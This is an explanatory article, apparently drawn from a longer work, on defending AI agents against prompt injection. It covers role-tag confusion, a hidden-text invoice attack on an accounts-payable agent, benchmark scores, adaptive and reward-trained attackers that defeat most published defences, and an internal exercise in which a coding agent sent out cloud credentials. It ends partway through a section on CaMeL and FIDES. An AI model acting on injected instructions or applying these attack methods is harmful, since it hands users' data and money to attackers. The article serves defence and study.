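# Layered defences for software that acts on AI output: input isolation, output checks, domain checks and sandboxing

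## How text a model reads can become an action

A language model takes in text and produces more text. When it is connected to email accounts, databases, payment systems or web browsers, the text it produces can set off an action. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. An agent that reads email reads whatever strangers send, and a stranger can write a message meant for the model instead of the agent's owner. This is called prompt injection, and nobody has found a way to rule it out inside the model itself. Developers therefore put several layers of protection around the model, so that if one fails, another may stop the attack or limit its damage.

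### From text to tool call

A model's words reach other software through tool calls, which are structured requests for software to do something. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the exchange in five steps. The application first sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a specification of the arguments it takes. The model responds with a tool call. If the user asked about the weather in Paris, the call contains the name of a weather tool and the argument "Paris". The application runs the matching code, then sends the output to the model in a second request, along with everything that came before. The model then either writes its answer or returns another tool call, which the application handles in the same way.

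Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that a model only emits a request, and other code runs the operation. Every harmful action therefore has to pass through ordinary code, where a developer can add a check.

The developer's standing instructions, the list of tools, the user's request, the earlier conversation and any document that a tool fetched all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. Vendors insert tags to mark roles such as system (the developer), user and tool. They train models to give developer instructions priority over the user's and to treat tool output as information rather than as instructions.

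To test whether models keep track of the role tags, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of the tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran the probes on a conversation about gardening in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. The probes gave passages in the style of the model's private reasoning an average probability of being reasoning of 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags. In that last case, the probability of "user" was 2%.

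So the style of the words decided how the model represented them, and the tag had little effect. This confusion also went along with successful attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where the probes measured the least confusion and 70% where they measured the most. Probes need access to a model's activations, so this evidence comes from models with open weights, and it's less clear how far it holds for the largest closed ones. But it suggests that tags don't reliably show a model who wrote which words.

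### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. According to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), the software developer Simon Willison coined the term in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a query into an input such as a web form, and the database executes it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's values separately so the database cannot execute a value as a command.

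In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that comparing the two misleads defenders. A database treats instructions and data as different things, whereas a language model only predicts the next token in a sequence. Training a model to prefer instructions over data, or highlighting the data for it, imposes a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection can be.

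Attackers can deliver the text in two ways. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker's text comes through the user's channel. The attacker is usually the user, trying to get a chatbot to break its developer's rules, but an honest user can also paste in a prompt that somebody else wrote, as an Anthropic employee did in an internal phishing exercise. In an indirect prompt injection, the text comes from content that the model reads during a task, such as a web page, an email or a code file. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form and compared it to running arbitrary code. When an application feeds retrieved text to a model, whoever wrote that text has a way to program the application. One poisoned page can reach every user whose agent opens it.

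Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do something its training taught it to refuse. Brodt and colleagues treat the two as separate steps of an attack and point out that jailbreaking is sometimes unnecessary. If the attacker wants an action that the model would normally perform anyway, getting the model to read the attacker's text may be enough.

People disagree about how much improved models will help. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the effective attacks of recent years as closer to social engineering, or manipulating people by deception, than to crude commands. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist such manipulation better than a human employee would, but says such a model is not always feasible or cost-effective. Like David C, it recommends designing the system so that a successful manipulation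 can't do much.

### Sources, sinks and the confused deputy

Designing a system that way starts with listing its sources and sinks. OpenAI borrows this method, called source-sink analysis, from conventional security engineering. A source is a place where an attacker's text can enter, and a sink is an action that does harm if the attacker steers it, such as sending data to a third party or following a link. An attack needs both. A model that reads hostile web pages but can only write a summary for its user has a source but few sinks. An agent that can make payments but reads only its owner's typed requests has a sink but almost no source. An attack becomes possible when untrusted input can influence a sink. Untrusted input is any text that someone other than the operator or user could have written or altered.

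Computer security had a name for the resulting failure, the "confused deputy", long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. University of Texas lecture notes with the same title explain the mechanism. A compiler, the program that translates source code, had permission to update the system's billing file, which ordinary users could not touch. The compiler also let each user choose a file for debugging output. When a user chose the billing file, the operating system checked only the compiler's permission and allowed the write, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

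The compiler in that story had authority from both the system and the user. It used the system's authority to carry out the user's request, and nobody broke an access rule. An agent is in the same position whenever it uses its owner's permissions to act on an email. David C argues that programmers could repair the compiler, but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so its builders have to manage the remaining risk.

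How bad that risk can get depends on what the agent can do. A system's blast radius is the most damage it could do if an attacker fully steered its model. David C equates this worst case with handing the attacker the agent's tools directly. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that safeguards and training have made failures less likely, while the possible damage grows with every new permission. A defence can reduce the likelihood of failure, the possible damage, or both, but one that only reduces the likelihood does not limit the damage from an attack that gets through.

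### An accounts-payable assistant

A company might give its finance team an agent that reads supplier emails and invoices, including invoices that suppliers link to. The agent can look up and correct records in the supplier database. It also drafts payments for a member of staff to release, sends confirmations to suppliers, and runs small scripts on spreadsheets.

Almost everything the model reads is a source. Emails and invoices come from outside, spreadsheets often arrive as attachments, and even the database holds names and notes that suppliers entered. The sinks are the record update, the payment draft, the outgoing email, the web request and the script.

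An invoice arrives with extra text in the same colour as the page, so a clerk sees nothing odd. In that text, the attacker asks the assistant to change a supplier's bank details, so that the next genuine payment goes to the attacker's account, and to send the supplier list to a link. The first request needs no jailbreak, because suppliers do change banks and updating their records is part of the assistant's work. The employee who later releases the payment sees a familiar supplier, a plausible amount and an account number that matches the database.

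Six layers can stand between this invoice and the damage.

| Layer | What it does | Where it meets the hostile invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Input marking | Labels or screens untrusted text before the model reads it | The invoice text on its way to the model |
| Separation by design | Keeps the model that chooses actions apart from untrusted text | The step from reading the invoice to choosing a tool call |
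| Output checks | Test what the model produces before software acts on it | The update to the bank details |
| Domain checks | Test the internet name in a link, often against an allowlist (a list of permitted names) | The link that would receive the supplier list |
| Exact-address checks | Test whether the full web address is already public | The same link, if its domain passes |
| Sandbox | Encloses running code and limits the files and network addresses it can reach | A script that tries to read or send the list |

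Different layers apply to the attacker's two requests. Sending the list out is exfiltration, the movement of private data to someone who should not have it. The data has to cross the network, where the last three layers operate. The change of bank details happens entirely inside the company's own systems, through a tool the assistant is supposed to use, so restrictions on outside traffic do not prevent it.

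### How testers score a defence

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal in a test. Testers also report the share of normal tasks that the agent still completes, because an assistant that refuses every invoice has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

The most common test suite for agents measures both. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated workplaces (office email and files, Slack, travel booking and banking) and wrote 97 ordinary tasks for agents. They paired these tasks with attacker goals to make 629 security cases, in which the data returned by the agent's tools contains the attacker's text. In the banking workplace, the closest to the accounts-payable assistant, one task is to pay a bill and one attacker goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.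 The suite has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairings, so scores from different years may be based on different cases.

AgentDojo reports three numbers. Benign utility is the fraction of tasks the agent solves when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the fraction of security cases in which it solves the user's task with no harmful side effect. The targeted attack success rate is the fraction in which the attacker achieves their goal. Ordinary code scores each case by checking the state of the simulated workplace afterwards, for example whether money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

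It is hard to defend an agent without stopping it from completing its tasks, because honest documents also contain instructions. A genuine invoice, for example, states which reference to quote and when payment is due. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn, a newer suite with longer workflows and helpful third-party instructions like these. A defence that ignored every instruction in fetched text would do badly on it.

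The attack success rate depends on the attacker. A static test replays a fixed collection of known attack texts. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and keeps revising the attempt to beat it, as a real opponent with time and a motive would. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences this way and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

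The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar jump with a single model in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The strongest existing AgentDojo attack succeeded 11% of the time against an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testers then developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tried them on others they had held back, and the success rate rose to 81%. A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks shows only that those attacks failed, and attacks adapted to the agent can still prove it unsafe.

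Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so an attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred tries. Real attempts are not independent. When CAISI ran five attacker goals 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. The formula would predict near certainty if every goal had a 57% success rate, but the goals varied widely in difficulty. They also varied in consequence, from an innocuous email to a malicious program on the user's machine, which the average does not show. For the finance team, one changed bank record could cost more than a hundred stray confirmations.

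A model can also have a low attack success rate because it is not capable enough to carry out the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones failed at the attacker's task even after accepting it. That pattern does not seem to hold universally. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Robustness varied sharply between the models and did not consistently track capability, and the contestants found at least one successful attack against every model.

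## Marking and screening untrusted text before the model reads it

The first layer does not change the agent's design. One model still reads the developer's instructions, the user's request and the hostile invoice, and the developer tries to make it treat the invoice only as information. The developer can mark the outside text, train the model to give that text less authority, or run a separate program that looks for attacks in it.

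### Marking outside text

The simplest measure is to tell the model in the developer's instructions not to obey anything in the document. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) found in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* that this had almost no effect on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. Their method, spotlighting, also changes how the document appears in the model's input, and they tested three versions.

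In delimiting, the application puts a symbol before and after the unchanged document and tells the model not to follow any instructions between them. This cut the attack success rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo by about half, from roughly 60%. Hines and colleagues still advise against it, because an attacker who learns the symbol can fake the boundary by typing it into the document.

Datamarking marks the whole text by replacing every space with an unusual character, so that "pay by Friday" reaches the model as "pay^by^Friday". The application explains the change in its instructions to the model. A character from the part of the Unicode standard reserved for private use works well, since ordinary text shouldn't contain it and the application can delete any copies beforehand. Encoding goes further and converts the document to a scheme such as base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits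 and a few symbols that the model has to decode as it works.

When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised documents, datamarking lowered the attack success rate from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding lowered it to zero. Datamarking did not measurably reduce performance on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse at its tasks, while the stronger GPT-4 could mostly handle encoded text, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for highly capable models.

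The attacks in this experiment were easy. All 1,000 test documents contained variations of a single attack, which told the model to drop its instructions and reply with a keyword, and nobody revised the attacks to beat the marking. The method may also work for a different reason than its inventors supposed. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the version it tested, which inserts a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body, worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the phrases that trigger the model. If so, the marks disrupted familiar attack phrases more than they showed the model where the text came from, and an attacker could look for phrases that still work when broken up.

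A related method, prompt sandwiching, leaves the document unchanged and repeats the user's request after it, so the model reads the genuine request last.

### Training the model to rank its sources

Marking depends on the model respecting the marks, which it was never trained to do. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, set out to train a model to respect them. They compare prompt injection to an old payphone trick. The telephone network carried its control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so a caller could get free calls by playing a 2600-hertz tone into the handset. The phone system eventually moved control signals to a separate channel.

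StruQ imitates that repair with a front end and a specially trained model. The front end is ordinary software that takes the developer's prompt and the outside data as two inputs and joins them with reserved tokens. It also deletes any text in the data that would turn into one of those tokens, repeating the deletion until none is left, so an attacker cannot type the real boundary into an invoice.

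The training teaches the model what the boundary means. Each example in an ordinary instruction dataset has a prompt p, some data d and a correct response r. Chen and colleagues left half of the examples unchanged and added the prompt and data of a second example, p′ and d′, to the data in the other half, producing (p, d + p′ + d′, r). The correct response stayed the same, so the model learned to answer p and ignore p′. They also put a fake answer and imitation boundary markers before p′ in half of the altered examples, because real attackers try to make a model act as if it has finished its first task.

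Chen and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, with attacks that tried to make the model print a chosen word. The fake-answer attack with genuine boundary markers worked 96% of the time on the ordinary models and never on the StruQ versions. No hand-written attack succeeded more than 2% of the time against StruQ, and the quality of normal answers barely changed. Automated attacks did better. One uses a second language model to rewrite the attack for each target, and StruQ cut its success rate from 97% to 9% on Llama but only from 100% to 36% on Mistral. The strongest uses the target's internal gradients, which only someone with the model's weights can compute. StruQ cut its success rate on Llama from 97% to 58%. Chen and colleagues say StruQ is not yet fully secure.

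OpenAI extended the idea to more sources of text in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). The paper compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program with the highest privileges, and proposes that models follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. The original scheme had three privilege levels, and Chen and colleagues note that OpenAI later used it in GPT-4o mini. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on synthetic conflicts between these levels, using model answers and then human feedback. That paper's own method uses five levels and penalises a violation more heavily when it overrides a more important rule. *IH-Challenge* (2026) offers a training dataset for the most capable models.

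A trained hierarchy depends on accurate labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that even ordinary training data teaches a model to trust system text, since the model nearly always obeys the system prompt in those conversations. Text with a privileged label then has more influence over the model, whoever wrote it, so training makes an attack stronger if the surrounding software labels a fetched page as a system message. Attackers can also forge role markers inside tool output, which fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that a model may judge a passage's source more by its style than by its tags.

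Signing is meant to replace such labels with something an attacker can't copy. Chen and colleagues describe an early proposal in which the developer swaps command words such as "delete" for encoded versions and tells the model to accept only those, so it should ignore a plain "delete" in an invoice. They consider the proposal's effectiveness unclear because nobody had built or tested a full version that could handle arbitrary prompts. The proposal also relies on the model to enforce the rule. Ordinary software could instead check a cryptographic signature on each segment before the model reads it. This would establish who sent the text, but not whether the text was true or whether someone else had taken over the sender's account.

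### Screening with classifiers

A classifier scores outside text before the main model reads it. If a document's score is too high, the application withholds the document, removes the suspect passage or stops the task. Otherwise the main model reads the document unchanged. Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and the research system PIGuard are all small BERT-type models that their developers trained on mixtures of harmless prompts and known attacks. Google sells a proprietary screening service, Model Armor. Developers like classifiers because they can add one without changing the main model.

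Two research systems use a test whose details the attacker isn't supposed to know, rather than searching for suspicious wording. Data Sentinel gives a separate model the document along with a request to repeat a secret key and ignore everything else. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the document has evidently diverted it, so the system flags the document. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the documents. A tool call that appears in both runs probably came from a document, because the second run didn't include the user's request.

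### What adaptive attacks did to these defences

Most of the original results came from fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested the defences for agents on 80 AgentDojo cases from the Slack, travel and office workplaces. Their main method was an automated search with up to 800 tries per case. A language model proposed an attack, a second model scored how close it came to succeeding, and the first model revised the best attempts. In the table, the fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard one.

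| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Adaptive attack succeeds (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Adaptive attack succeeds (GPT-5 Mini) | Normal tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
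| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Spotlighting barely protected Gemini 2.5 Pro. The search needed a median of 14 tries to find a working attack, compared with 13 with no defence. Many successful attacks described the attacker's task as a step the agent had to take before it could finish the user's task, so reminding the model of the user's request did not help. GPT-5 Mini resisted better, and spotlighting seems to have helped it. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger search would break it too, but they did not run one.

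PIGuard resisted attacks best among the classifiers, but the agent completed only about half as many normal tasks with it. PromptGuard left normal work almost untouched but stopped very few attacks. Protect AI's 81% attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini looks worse than no defence, but the figures aren't quite comparable because Nasr and colleagues excluded cases where the detector mistook the secret the attacker wanted for an attack and deleted it. They still see some value in classifiers, which are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

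The trained defences also failed. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama trained on pairs of responses to prefer the one that ignores an injection. Its developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the search raised it to 96%. Against StruQ, an attacker model trained through trial and reward succeeded in every case Nasr and colleagues tried, mostly by imitating system-level instructions. They compare these results with earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks gave no lasting protection but training against attacks that kept improving gave some.

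Defences that relied on secret tests were no safer. The attack on Data Sentinel redefined the terms of the user's task so that the model did the attacker's task while appearing to do its own. On Llama, a search that used no knowledge of the defence beat MELON in 76% of cases. This rose to 95% once the attacker knew to make the hostile text behave differently during a summary.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Of the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, the participants collectively beat all of them and the search beat 69%. The comparison somewhat favours the participants, since many of them worked on each scenario and the search had only one run. Still, a defence that withstands an automated search may fail against a determined person.

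Automated attackers have since improved. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to write injections. It writes a group of attempts for each training case, the defended model responds, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The attack model has no access to the defended model's internals. A strong defence makes training difficult because almost every reward is zero. The attack model stops trying phrasings other than the few that happened to work, and the many failures outweigh the few successes in training. Yin and colleagues therefore added a bonus for variety, which grows as successes become rarer, and gave the rare successes more weight.

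PISmith trained its attacker on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset and tested it on 13 datasets against Meta-SecAlign-8B, the smaller version of Meta SecAlign. Fixed attacks succeeded in 4% to 7% of cases and ordinary reward training in 5%, while PISmith succeeded in 87% on a single attempt and 100% within ten attempts. With 300 more varied examples, its single-attempt rate rose to 99%. An attacker can therefore do the intensive training once, in private, and then need only one or two tries on the real target.

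On AgentDojo, PISmith succeeded at the first attempt in 62% of cases against GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI trained with the instruction hierarchy. Against GPT-5-nano it succeeded in 24%, compared with only 2% for the best fixed attack. When Yin and colleagues added more varied agent tasks to the attacker's training, its success rate against GPT-5-nano rose to 52% at the first attempt and 75% with ten attempts. Both targets are small models, so the results don't show how the largest ones would do. Yin and colleagues also compared seven other defences on one open model. None both withstood the attack and preserved the model's usefulness, and the more resistant ones mostly achieved their resistance by blocking harmless text as well.

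### How often attacks on a strong model succeed

The most favourable figures come from the largest models. Anthropic reports that on Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and around 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, about 9.5% of attacks would succeed within 100 attempts, so these targets, like CAISI's, probably varied in difficulty.

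These are a vendor's figures for its own model, and the benchmark differs from AgentDojo, so they aren't directly comparable with the 99% for spotlighting on Gemini. They do suggest that a strong model today is much harder to hijack than the models researchers first tried these defences on. A 5–6% chance is still high for the accounts-payable assistant, because an attacker can send a hundred invoices for almost nothing and needs only one of them to change a bank record. Anthropic itself says that protection in the model will never be fully effective and cannot stand alone.

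### Injections that resemble social engineering

Early injections were crude. OpenAI says an attacker could once edit a Wikipedia article to include instructions for AI agents, and models would often follow them. As models got better at ignoring such text, attackers began to write messages that would also fool a person, with a plausible sender, a business reason and a claim that somebody had already approved the request. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack on ChatGPT that used an ordinary-looking email about company restructuring and worked half the time in tests.

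OpenAI argues that a classifier in front of the model usually misses such an attack. The email contains no telltale phrases, so the classifier has to determine whether its claims are true, which is as hard as detecting a lie, and often without the necessary information. The same applies to the finance team, because "Our bank details have changed" is an ordinary sentence in an invoice and the classifier can't check it with the supplier.

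Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. One version falsely claimed that somebody had already authorised the email assistant to act, and the other made an ordinary request. They tested whether PromptGuard and its successor could tell the two apart, scoring each classifier by how often it would rank a random email with a false claim above a random neutral one. The two classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59, where guessing scores 0.5. Their developers never trained them for this task, and nothing in the email alone shows whether the claim is true, so the low scores reflect the limits of reading a document in isolation more than the classifiers' quality.

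Training had side effects in the same experiment. When the user had asked only for a summary, ordinary Llama wrongly replied to 54% of the emails with false claims, and Meta SecAlign to 88%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign may have learned to resist the wording of familiar injections but not to recognise what the user had authorised. On a separate set of 4,300 human-written injections, neither model did what the attacker asked. But when told to flag suspicious content, Llama flagged about 90% of the injections and SecAlign only 55%, so a model trained to ignore hostile text may also become less likely to report it.

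Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote emails and revised them against an assistant running the same model. The original emails had produced an unauthorised reply in fewer than 1% of cases. After up to 15 rounds of revision in each of three separate runs, the attack worked in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. It most often forged an earlier message from the user, which the assistant accepted as genuine. Emails written for Claude also worked in 63% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 93% on Gemini 3 Pro. The assistant only had to send an email, which its instructions allowed with the user's permission, so the experiment doesn't predict how often a model would hand over credentials. It does show that a false statement about permission can succeed where an obvious command fails.

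Hostile text sometimes reaches the model in the user's own prompt rather than in a document. In February 2026, as part of a controlled exercise, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee a phishing email that looked like a normal request for help and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of Anthropic's 25 runs.

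None of the methods in this layer addresses that case. The text came from the user, whom a model trained on an instruction hierarchy learns to obey, and a classifier that detects departures from the user's wishes would have found none. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing, and that only limits on the network and the file system would have stopped the attack. After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The prompt had previously needed a deceived employee, but it could now reach an agent as an indirect injection, so Anthropic added a distinctive string to the thread to reveal whether any agent had read it.

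### Can a model separate data from instructions?

Specialists disagree about how far these defences can go. Chen and colleagues regard mixing prompt and data in one string as a design mistake, like the payphone network's, and hope that better training will produce a model that never looks for instructions in the data. David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre, argues that marking and training can only make a model less likely to confuse the two. The results of adaptive attacks support his view of today's models, but they can't prove it about future ones, because breaking one defence doesn't show that the next will fail.

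Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make a different objection, which would apply even if separating instructions from data worked. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The claim of approval is data, but the right action depends on whether it is true. A model that took no direction from outside text would ignore genuine approvals along with false ones.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply contextual integrity, a theory of privacy from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, to an agent's actions. The theory judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting, which depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is and the terms on which it is shared. On this view, an attacker falsifies one of these details, for example by forging a sender or inventing an approval, so that an improper action appears proper.

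From this they derive a limit on an agent that has verified some of its evidence but not all of it. Two situations can look identical to such an agent. In the first, the department head really approved a refund. In the second, an attacker invented the approval, and nothing the agent has verified contradicts it. Since the agent sees the same thing both times, it must issue the refund with the same probability p in both. It then wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − p and carries out the attack with probability p. The two error rates add up to 1, so reducing one raises the other.

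The argument is sound, but only for cases the agent can't tell apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the proof does not show such cases will always exist. If the agent can check a signature, ask the user or look in a trusted record, it can tell the two situations apart. For a change of bank details, a phone call to a number already on file would usually be enough. They reply that an attacker can invent endless kinds of claim, while each check covers only some of them, and that fully autonomous agents will meet more and more claims they can't verify.

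Other experiments in the same paper suggest that clearer instructions also reduce the ambiguity. When one message thread combined an authorised internal task with an unauthorised email to an outsider, GPT-5.2 sent the email in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. After the user said that outside communication needed their approval, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped sending it, while GPT-5.2 still sent it in 12% of cases. No attacker was involved, so part of what looks like susceptibility to injection may be confusion about what the user allowed.

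Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, add that false data can steer an agent without any injected instruction. They found ways to make browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, click wherever an attacker chose, and to run an attacker's code through Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They conclude that current agents don't isolate trusted data from untrusted data, which is different from separating data from instructions. Training a model to ignore commands in a web page won't help if a false fact on the page misleads the agent.

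The case for more training rests on the decline in failures that Anthropic reports. OpenAI also says most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because its safety training leads the agent to refuse. The independent tests partly support these claims. AgentDojo's standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, and the adaptive search broke that model less easily than the others. Developers could also train against attackers like PISmith, as its creators suggest. A lower failure rate is useful because it makes attacks take more effort and stops people who won't revise theirs. But an attack that succeeds can still do as much damage as before.

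Designs that keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions don't depend on that rate in the same way. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's objection still applies to them, because an agent that can't be influenced by a forged approval can't act on a real one either.

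## Separating the model that decides from the text that cannot be trusted

The designs in this layer assume that a model may follow instructions in a hostile invoice it reads. Developers therefore split the agent into a part that reads outside text but has no tools and a part that uses tools but never reads outside text. An attacker can still fool the part that reads, and how much the attacker gains depends on what the two parts pass to each other.

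### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023) proposed the basic version in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and can use tools. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted input, and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them, carries out the steps and stores the results.

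Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model outputs instructions for the controller to fetch the email, store it as VAR1, and have VAR1 summarised. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2, and notifies the privileged model only that the summary is ready. The privileged model then instructs the controller to show VAR2 to the user. It uses the two names without ever receiving the sender's text.

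Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it to the privileged model. Free text must never reach the privileged model, even after the quarantined model has rewritten it, because a summary of hostile text can still contain the hostile instruction.

Willison proposed this design but published no tests of it. He called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. He also worried that a developer could undo all of the protection by adding one feature that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model.

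Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a gap that Willison had missed. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document that he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model does the extracting, and anyone who can write in the notes can make it return a different address. The plan then runs as written, and the document goes to the attacker. Willison's pattern protects the control flow (which steps run and in what order) but leaves the data flow (which values go into those steps) open to attack.

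### CaMeL: a plan written as code

The DeepMind team's answer was CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning"), which Debenedetti, Shumailov and others introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python, using only the user's request. A custom interpreter then runs the program one operation at a time. When a step requires understanding a text, the program calls the quarantined model, which must answer in a set format, such as an email address.

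The interpreter attaches a label to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. In CaMeL, these labels are called capabilities. A value computed from other values inherits their labels, so an address that the quarantined model found in an email is as untrusted as the email. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is ordinary code that uses the labels to determine whether to allow the call, refuse it or ask the user.

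Suppose someone on the finance team types, "Update Northgate Paper's record from their latest invoice, and email them a confirmation." In simplified form, the plan and its labels would look like this:

```
invoice = get_latest_invoice("Northgate Paper")
    # came from: a supplier's email            UNTRUSTED

bank = ask_quarantined_model("Find the bank details", invoice)
    # came from: invoice                       UNTRUSTED

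contact = get_supplier_contact("Northgate Paper")
    # came from: a field that staff maintain   TRUSTED

update_bank_details("Northgate Paper", bank)
    # policy: bank details must be TRUSTED     -> stop, ask the user

send_email(to=contact, body="We have received your invoice.")
    # policy: recipient must be TRUSTED        -> allow
```

The hidden text in the invoice can make the quarantined model return the attacker's account number, but it can't change that number's label, so the update stops until a person approves it. The confirmation email goes out because its address came from the company's own records. If the plan had taken the address from the invoice's letterhead, the policy would have stopped it too. The attacker's other request, to send the supplier list to a link, fails earlier because no line of the program does that and nothing in the invoice can add one.

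Only one rule, the policy for that tool, protects the bank details. The interpreter does not treat an account number as more important than an invoice number. Without the policy, the program would have saved the attacker's account number, just as Bob's document was misdirected in the DeepMind example.

In CaMeL's published results, as reported in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), the system solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack of the kind it was meant to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. Using a small quarantined model can offset part of this overhead, because extracting an address is easier than writing a program. That model could even run on the user's own computer,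 so that the company supplying the planning model would never see the user's documents.

### Labels on a running conversation

A plan written in advance suits a request that determines every step, but with a request such as "If one of my emails asks for a meeting, put it in the calendar", the agent has to read the emails before it can decide what to do. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft for such cases. FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses its next tool call after seeing the last result, and tracks labels on the conversation.

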